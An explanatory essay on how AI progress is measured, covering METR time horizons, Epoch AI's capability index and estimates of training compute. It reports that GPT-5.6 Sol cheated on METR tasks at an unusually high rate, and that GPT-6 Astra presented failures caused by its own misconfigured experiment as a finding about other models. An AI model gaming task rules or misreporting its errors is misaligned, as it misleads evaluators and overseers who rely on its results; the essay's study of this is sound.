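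Some analysts have also used the curve to work out how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need for the task, which would give each agent a half-life. He later concluded that the rate falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't support either conclusion, because it mixes changes in risk within a task with differences between tasks.

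Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of two kinds of task, and its chance of still being on track halves every ten minutes in the hard kind and every ten hours in the easy kind. The risk of failure per minute never changes within either kind. But the agent's overall success rate falls from 100% to 74% over the first ten minutes of task length, and only from 47% to 44% between one hour and two, because by then it has failed nearly all the hard tasks. Someone who saw only the overall curve would conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Zhao shows that the curve can't distinguish this explanation from a mix of easy and hard tasks whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as it was for GPT-5.

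Zhao ran four experiments on two openly available models and found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. A step may therefore be harder for a model in a long task than in a short one, so multiplying the success rates of shorter pieces could overestimate its chance of success on a month-long task.

### What counts as a success?

A model can also pass a task without having the ability that the task is meant to test, most simply by remembering the answer. About a third of the tasks in HCAST have public solutions, which have almost certainly ended up in training data. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR's original paper used. Eleven of them had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Memory could raise the horizons, and it could also raise their growth rate if newer models remember more.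 Witkin counts the exposed tasks but doesn't estimate how many successes memory explains.

The other way is to break the task's rules. This used to be a minor nuisance for METR, but it made the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost meaningless. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. The result depends on what METR does with those attempts:

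| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three methods is satisfactory. Counting every attempt in which a model cheated as a failure can make the horizon too short, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting them all as successes makes it too long. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

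METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It based its judgment that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was sensible for a safety decision, but because METR used the trend to interpret the model, its result isn't new evidence for the trend. The test was also less independent than METR's usual measurements of public models. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, although METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response.

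METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat. Two equally capable models could therefore get quite different horizons under the standard method because one cheats more. If a company changed its training in a way that affected cheating, the result could look like a change in ability on the chart.

### Are the tasks too tidy?

Witkin's first complaint is what he calls "task unrealism". He cites METR's own paper, which lists five ways in which its tasks differ from real work. A program has to be able to score every answer, which leaves little room for open-ended problems or value judgements. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, and it rarely has to economise on a limited resource. A single mistake seldom ruins the attempt, and the environment doesn't change unless the agent changes it.

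METR broke these differences down into 16 "messiness factors" and used them to score every task that takes a person a minute or longer. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result, because those tasks are the closest to what software engineers do.

The 30% figure is out of date, since the newest model in that paper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. METR's better answer is that success on the paper's messier tasks had been rising at a similar pace to success on the tidier ones. Messiness in this range seems to delay progress, with no sign that it limits how far progress can go. But even METR's messiest tasks are self-contained and can be scored automatically, so the comparison can't show what happens in work that has neither feature.

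METR accepts this limit. In a January note on how to interpret its results, METR (2026) asked whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets the usual feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or could do the whole project alone. It said the question has no right answer, because none of its tasks involves back-and-forth with a human. METR and Witkin therefore disagree less about the facts than about whether the chart is useful. Witkin thinks it is useless, while METR thinks it is informative about a limited kind of work.

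One way to test who is right is to check whether the pattern appears in other fields. METR's follow-up study found it in several. A reader who replied to Witkin noted that some sceptics had predicted that it would not appear when the original paper came out. But the method doesn't work everywhere. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's own results on video understanding, where the time a task takes people was only weakly related to whether AI systems succeeded. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Without a strong relationship, the 50% point can still be calculated, but it is a poor guide to which tasks a model can do.

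Evidence from WeirdML, another machine-learning benchmark, is more favourable. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found that a single curve fits the horizons of models from June 2023 to February 2026 very well. However, a language model estimated the human times, which weakens this support. The horizon lengths also aren't comparable with METR's, because the WeirdML estimates assume a typical AI researcher with no AI assistance. METR let people use language models on its RE-Bench tasks, which would make them faster and the horizons shorter.

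The recent acceleration may cover fewer kinds of task than the long-run growth. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML, where models work without external tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change there. Still, it warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

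### Work that no program can grade

There is good reason to expect such a difference, because AI developers improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and is trained to repeat what succeeded. This works well when a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded, as with code or a maths problem. It is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

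Kinniment and colleagues tried to measure the gap with the judgement tasks in METR's November update, which they chose for their relevance to automating AI research. According to Newsroom America, they asked models to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs found none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist long sceptical of benchmarks, welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

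These are only two kinds of task, and researchers at an evaluation organisation may be especially hard to impress with a new evaluation. Still, the results contrast sharply with the same update's finding that leading models could finish software tasks that take a person about a working week.

Epoch AI ran a similar test, giving six leading models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and graders applied the standards they would use for a colleague. In October 2026 the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

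Hong and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the models are 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier requirements, and an employer would have sent back any of these pieces of work if an employee had handed it in. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment, it set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, despite having been given many examples of Epoch AI's style. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

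Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. The average across the remaining tasks therefore slightly understates what the models can do.

Newer models didn't change the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of general capability, and none met the standard for an employee. All the tasks come from one small research institute, so, like METR's, they don't represent the whole economy. But the results show that a model can have a very long horizon on checkable software tasks and still need a person to correct its everyday work.

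*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a larger and more contentious estimate of the gap. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI handles research work inside their companies. Naam calculated that, at 80% success, horizons based on METR's series are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

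The ratios are rough. Naam estimated the models' horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's index, not from METR measurements. The 80% horizon is also sensitive to which curve is fitted, and the companies defined and graded their own tasks. Naam's point about growth would be more damaging if it held up, because a widening gap would mean that the trend itself doesn't carry over to real work, whereas a constant gap of 33 times would only delay when a given ability appears there. But four months is about one doubling on METR's chart, which is too short to tell a widening gap from a constant one.

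### What the errors are worth in months

At METR's latest pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the disputes over levels translate into time as follows:

| Source of doubt | Size | Doublings | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error in the human times | 2.3× | 1.2 | 4 |
| Newcomers compared with engineers who know the code | 5× to 18× | 2.3 to 4.2 | 8 to 15 |
| Width of the interval for Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours) | 12× | 3.6 | 13 |
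| Treatment of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | at least 24× | 4.6 | 16 or more |
| METR-based estimates compared with OpenAI's internal work | 33× | 5.0 | 18 |

Even allowing for all of these objections, the data show rapid exponential growth on checkable software tasks. The exact doubling time is less certain, but it is around eight months even with the harsh correction for expert times. Estimates of an individual model's horizon are much less reliable. The data are not precise enough to show that one leading model has twice the horizon of another, or that a model passed 40 hours in a particular month.

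Applying the trend to whole jobs is less certain, because the last column of the table assumes that other work improves as fast as checkable software tasks. For work that depends on judgement or on dealing with other people, METR and Epoch AI have so far produced only a few snapshots, too few to estimate a doubling time.

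## Is there a broader measure of capability than task length?

METR's time horizons mostly cover software tasks that a program can grade. Other benchmarks test other abilities, but each is informative for only a few years, because most models score close to zero on a hard new benchmark, and once the best models all score close to 100%, their scores no longer show which is better. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a longer period by combining 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch AI wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind paid for the paper, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

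### How the index works

Epoch AI borrowed the idea from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and each model has an ability, which is its ECI score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. WeirdML, the machine-learning benchmark from the previous section, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes:

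| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better for telling apart two models that are both near 145 points, while WeirdML still gives some information about models that are much weaker or stronger.

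Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark scores. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any steady rise in ability over time is a finding rather than an assumption. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are relative to those two.

### How a harder test extends the scale

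Suppose that five invented models have taken one or both of two tests:

| Model | Old test | New test | Fitted ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 100 |
| B | 73% | 5% | 110 |
| C | 88% | 12% | 120 |
| D | 98% | 50% | 140 |
| E | not taken | 73% | 150 |

The formula is easier to use in the form log-odds = slope × (ability − difficulty). Because the scale is arbitrary, we can give the old test a difficulty of 100 and a slope of 0.1. Model A scored 50%, which has log-odds of 0, so its ability is 100. B's 73% has log-odds of about 1 and C's 88% has log-odds of about 2, so their abilities are about 110 and 120.

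B and C also took the new test, so we can place it on the same scale. Their log-odds on it are about −3 and −2. They are ten points apart in ability, so the new test's slope is also 0.1, and its difficulty is 20 points above C's ability, at 140. D scored 50% on the new test, so its ability is 140. E scored 73%, so its ability is 150. The old test could hardly have separated D from E, because the formula predicts scores of 98% for D and 99% for E. A and E never took the same test, but we can now say that they are 50 points apart.

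A small change in a weak model's score can distort this link. If C had scored 18% on the new test instead of 12%, the same arithmetic would give the test a slope of 0.15 and a difficulty of 130. D would fall to 130, and E, the strongest model, would fall 13 points to about 137. A single odd result matters much less in the real index, because it has many more links and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

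### The choice of benchmarks and training for the test

The index measures only what its benchmarks test, and the mix of benchmarks can affect how models rank. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but on software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Fable 5.1 might have ranked first overall if the index had included more software engineering benchmarks.

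Developers may also publish only their favorable results. To limit this bias, Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results.

It is harder to correct for developers who train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a student to the SAT. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this is more common with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the index may understate how far behind they are. If such training raised every new model's score by the same amount, the growth rate would not change. But if developers do more of it than they used to, some of the measured growth isn't real, and we can't tell from the index how much.

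Benchmarks contain mistakes too. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports on a check of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI runs. The corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. A test that marks every model too harshly does limited damage to the index, because the fit assigns the test a higher difficulty. The damage is greater if the errors make a perfect score impossible, since the formula assumes a strong enough model will approach 100%.

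### The trend and its break in 2024

These are some of the models that set a record when they came out, with the scores they had on 1 September 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121 to 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 133 to 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 159 | 156 to 161 |
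| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159 to 166 |

Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting models that don't write out their reasoning and another to those that do. The non-reasoning line runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, and rises by 6 points a year. The reasoning line starts in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-mini and rises by 14 points a year. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already almost five points above the other, a one-off jump equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

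In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and estimated that growth had risen from about 8 points a year to about 15. The analysis used scores going back to December 2021, and Epoch AI warns that those from before 2023 are very uncertain.

In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall, although several curves that bend upwards did almost as well. The two lines don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because developers started to use more reinforcement learning and more compute at inference in the same few months.

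The latest records are above the trend. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points more than the previous record, and Hong found later that month that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. The trend line Epoch AI fitted in September predicts about 168 for early November, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2's score is at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the line.

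The six-point gap is weak evidence of a new acceleration. Epoch AI re-estimates every score as new results come in, and it has changed its statistical method since it fitted the line. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 between two Epoch AI publications, so refitting may account for part of the gap.

### Why one series is straight and the other exponential

Epoch AI's index rises by a roughly constant number of points a year, while METR's time horizons double every few months. These trends are compatible because both organizations use essentially the same formula, but Epoch AI reports ability directly and METR converts it into hours. In METR's formula, the logarithm of the time horizon represents ability, and the logarithm of the time the task takes a person represents difficulty. If ability rises by the same amount each year, the time horizon doubles at regular intervals.

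When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, which is also 4.3 months. The agreement is only a weak check, because the 5-point rule came from comparing the two series.

The choice of units strongly affects how progress looks. The time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, a larger increase in minutes than all the progress before it. On the index, the score rose from 150 to 155.

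### Does every point mean the same amount?

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size. Each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but exam marks don't measure ability in equal steps. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but we can't say that they are 50% better, or that getting the next two right would take an equal gain in ability.

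The S-shaped curve in the ECI's formula determines the size of a point. On every benchmark, it treats a rise from 50% to 88% as twice as large as one from 27% to 50%. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the data as well. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the scores would determine only the models' order, not the distances between them. He accepts that replacing one common curve with another would change only the details of the chart.

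Lewis is more concerned that people design benchmarks to tell apart the models available at the time. Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and reasoning in several steps, which are strengths of reasoning models. Their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older benchmarks. The new tests may have weighted the index towards what the new models do best, making steady progress look like an acceleration. He thinks METR's suite has a similar flaw where very short tasks give way to longer ones. If so, this may be why the two series sped up around the same time.

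Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's slope and allows for it, so steeper benchmarks would produce faster growth only if the assumed curve were also wrong or the index had shifted towards different skills. Lewis's explanation would also account for the lack of acceleration on WeirdML, which used one set of tests throughout, but that series is too short to show whether he is right.

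Better benchmarks wouldn't remove the problem entirely. If the best time horizon in three successive years is one, two and four hours, progress is steady when measured in doublings but accelerating when measured in hours. We can't determine from the data which unit matches "capability". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes using this kind of scale to detect a rapid acceleration if AI systems begin to automate AI research. Lewis's objection is most serious for that use. The index did change from 6 to 14 points a year, but that doesn't establish that AI progress more than doubled in speed.

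### Forecasts that don't need equal units

The index can still show how many months one model is behind another, because rescaling its points doesn't change which model reached a given level first. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 when it came out in July 2026. The first model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro in March, so Kimi K3 was about four months behind. The 90% interval for Kimi K3's score is 154.7 to 159.7, so the gap could be from about three to seven months, but that uncertainty comes from the measurements, not the units.

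Forecasters can also use the index to predict benchmark scores. By the formula, a model needs an ECI of about 152 to score 80% on ARC-AGI and about 163 for the same score on WeirdML. Epoch AI's trend line reached the first level in late September 2025 and the second around the end of June 2026. Anyone can check these predictions against the actual scores without deciding what one point on the index means.

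Short extrapolations are also fairly safe, because a trend that is straight on one scale will be nearly straight over a few months on any similar, smoothly stretched scale. The choice of scale matters much more over several years. At 14 points a year, the index would pass 200 around the end of 2028, but no current model is near that level, so there are no results showing what such a model could do.

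## How many operations go into training a frontier model?

Forecasters often extrapolate training compute to predict what future models will be able to do, because developers have made models more capable partly by using more compute to train them. Lawmakers also use training compute to decide which models to regulate. But the companies that train the largest models rarely publish the figure, so most of the available numbers are outsiders' estimates.

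### Three methods, tried on one model

Epoch AI estimates training compute from a model's size and training data, from the chips and time used to train it, or from its benchmark scores. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, to try all three methods, though the model is now far behind the frontier.

The first method uses the formula:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

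Two of the six operations process the token, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameters. Those four make up two calculations for each parameter, each with one multiplication and one addition. The first finds how a small change in the parameter would affect the error in the network's prediction. The second finds how a small change in the parameter's input would affect that error, which is needed to work out the adjustments for the layer before. If the developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

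Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The second method multiplies chips, time, peak speed and utilisation. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of work on H100 chips. With the 16,384 chips that Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, gives for this model, that is about 78 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and Meta reported utilisation of around 40%:

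3.084 × 10^7 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The second answer is 16% higher than the first. Meta's chip-hours probably include some time lost to hardware failures. The factor of 6 also omits some of the work of comparing tokens with each other, which adds a few per cent for a model like this one. Someone who didn't know the utilisation and assumed the usual 30% to 50% would get between 3.3 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25 operations, which is still a fairly narrow range.

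For the third method, Epoch AI takes models whose training compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve to their scores on each benchmark. It then reads off how much compute would normally produce the new model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and tried to recover the right answer:

| Method | Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B |
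|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 40% utilisation | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| Benchmark scores, with other Llama 3 models in the fit | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Benchmark scores, with no Llama 3 models in the fit | 4.6 × 10^25 |

Those are good results for the benchmark method. Its average error was a factor of 2.2, and its estimate for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was 4.6 times the true compute. Newer models get better scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates how much newer ones used, and this bias grows over time. Epoch AI didn't apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also excludes reasoning models, because they use extra compute at inference, so the method doesn't cover most of the models that forecasters now want to know about.

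Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, the factor of 6 in the first method applies only to the active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by the active parameters and the number of tokens gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total number of parameters instead would give 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high.

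For closed models, outsiders usually don't know the number of active parameters or training tokens, so they estimate the number of operations from the hardware. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis of leaked data by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which suggested that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At one-third utilisation, 25,000 of them would perform 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days, the same as Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4.

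### Five times a year since 2020

As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, or about 10,000× in all. It counts a model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is 4× to 6× a year. In the roughly 5.7 years that growth of 5× a year takes to reach 10,000×, 4× a year would give about 2,800× and 6× a year about 28,000×.

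Epoch AI's earlier estimates were slightly lower. In 2022 it found that the training compute of notable models had grown about 4× a year since 2010, and it later recommended 4× to 5× for both notable and frontier models. These estimates cover different models and periods, and the differences between them are about as large as the uncertainty in each, so the differences are weak evidence that growth has sped up.

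A training run can use more compute because it has more chips, because each chip is faster or because it goes on for longer. Epoch AI estimated how much each of these contributed from 2018 onwards:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | About two fifths |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | About a third |
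| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | About a quarter |

The three factors multiply to about 3.6×, but Epoch AI's direct estimate for the same analysis was 4.2×. They differ because developers disclose different details about different models. For the models with all three details, the combined growth was 4.3×. All three figures are below the newer estimate of 5×. Utilisation may also have improved by about 1.1× a year, but Epoch AI had utilisation figures for only 22 models and left it out.

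The number of chips has recently grown faster than the table suggests. The largest run in Rahman's comparison for 2016 used 800 chips, and eight years later Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 20 times as many, a growth rate of a little under 1.5× a year. In September 2026, 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), an article on a Chinese games site, reported that OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the company had trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. That is over six times as many as Meta used two years earlier, and each chip is faster.

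### Why runs should stop getting longer

In a separate analysis of 38 frontier language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that the length of training runs had grown 1.4× a year (90% interval 1.3× to 1.5×). It expects runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, because a developer who wants a model by a certain date can often get a better one by waiting and then starting a shorter run.

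Suppose that the developer chooses its chips and training methods at the start and can't change them later. Starting a month later loses a month of training, but the developer can use better chips and methods for the remaining time. If better chips and methods together multiply the value of each month of training by G every year, a run of L years that ends on a fixed date achieves an amount proportional to:

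L × G^(−L)

This is largest when L = 1 / ln G. Epoch AI assumes that training methods improve 3× a year and that the performance of chips per dollar improves 1.35× a year, so G is 4.05. The natural logarithm of 4.05 is about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The same formula shows how much a developer would lose by choosing a different length:

| Length of run | Result, compared with the best length |
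|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

Nine months is therefore a soft limit. A developer who trains for a whole year loses only about 6%, but also gains very little over a six-month run, which frees the chips much sooner. Faster progress in training methods would shorten the limit, and Epoch AI's interval for it runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. The limit also assumes that the developer can't change anything mid-run. That may be too strict, since Epoch AI thinks developers could add new chips during a run with some engineering effort.

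If these trends continue, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×, and the doubling time would rise from 5.2 months to 6.5. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

### Why GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5

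Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used to take about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how OpenAI divided its compute between two stages of training.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems, increasingly by reinforcement learning. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they found ways to train reasoning models that made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these methods let a developer get the same performance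 with a tenth of the pre-training compute. A model that used to need 100 units of compute for pre-training and one for post-training would now need ten and one, so total training compute would fall by almost 90%.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but would have needed more experiments, high-quality training problems and time. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

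OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that the company had around 500,000 at the start of 2025. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the old pattern, and he estimated that a training run of that size would occupy at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, for months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments.

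Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that started with a hundredth of the compute used for pre-training would catch up in eight months, and after that it could grow only as fast as the whole budget. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and the public estimates for GPT-6 Astra suggest that the prediction was right.

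### What "training compute" leaves out

GPT-5 also shows that the compute for a final training run can fall while the cost of developing models rises. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Much of that paid for experiments, which the usual definition of training compute excludes. If the experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5.

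Reinforcement learning makes even the final run harder to measure. The model has to generate attempts before it can train on them, and generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, whereas training on one takes about six. The developer may then discard many of the attempts. An outsider would need to know how many tokens the model generated and how many of them it trained on, and developers seldom publish either number. The hardware method is also less reliable here, because chips usually run further below their peak speed when they generate text than when they process existing text.

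Developers can also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one, and there is no agreed answer. Including it could mean counting the same large run several times, once for each small model, while leaving it out lets a developer make a capable model look as if it took little compute to train.

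Two runs of 10^26 FLOP can also take different amounts of chip time, because developers increasingly train in 8-bit arithmetic, which most chips do about twice as fast as 16-bit.

### How little is known about the latest runs

Until recently, the largest training run with a public estimate was that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In October 2026, *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP, more than 50 million times the 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP for GPT-1 in 2018. Those two bounds place it between 9 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP.

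Brockman's remark about the chips makes this plausible. A Grace Blackwell chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30% to 50% utilisation, 100,000 of them would take 83 to 139 days to do 9 × 10^26 operations, which is a normal length for a training run. This check is rough because it relies on a second-hand report of an interview and an assumed number format.

If the estimate is right, OpenAI's training runs have grown much more slowly than 5× a year since GPT-4. They increased from 2.1 × 10^25 to about 9 × 10^26 operations in roughly three and a half years, which is 43-fold, or 2.9× a year. Growth of 5× a year would have produced a 280-fold increase. The largest public estimate has grown even more slowly, by about 1.8× in the 14 months after Grok 4. This doesn't prove that growth has slowed, because there may be larger runs that nobody outside the companies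 can estimate. But a slowdown in the last two years could easily be missed in an average since 2020.

The most surprising new evidence is Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many with considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) drew attention to the statement on LessWrong on 5 December 2026, and an Anthropic researcher clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. These models, some of which were the most capable available when they came out, used at most a fifth as much compute as Grok 4. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was higher, at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

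The disclosure also showed how far off a careful outside estimate can be. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes such estimates on LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He worked backwards from what Anthropic charges per token to the number of active parameters, and then assumed that the company used the most efficient amount of data for a model of that size. In his reply to backslashN, he changed two of his assumptions:

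| | Active parameters | Tokens per parameter | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier guess | 650 billion | 120 | 78 trillion | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Revised guess | 450 billion | 60 | 27 trillion | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The last two columns follow from the other two and the factor of 6. Together, the two modest changes reduce the answer by a factor of four. If tokens are proportional to parameters, compute rises with the square of the number of parameters, so an estimate of the model's size that is off by a factor of 3 makes the compute estimate off by a factor of 9.

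Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models. Nesov thinks its largest, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He also expects Anthropic to begin pre-training a larger model in January 2027 and guesses it will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. He had previously expected 6 × 10^27 for a 2027 frontier model, though he was counting 8-bit operations.

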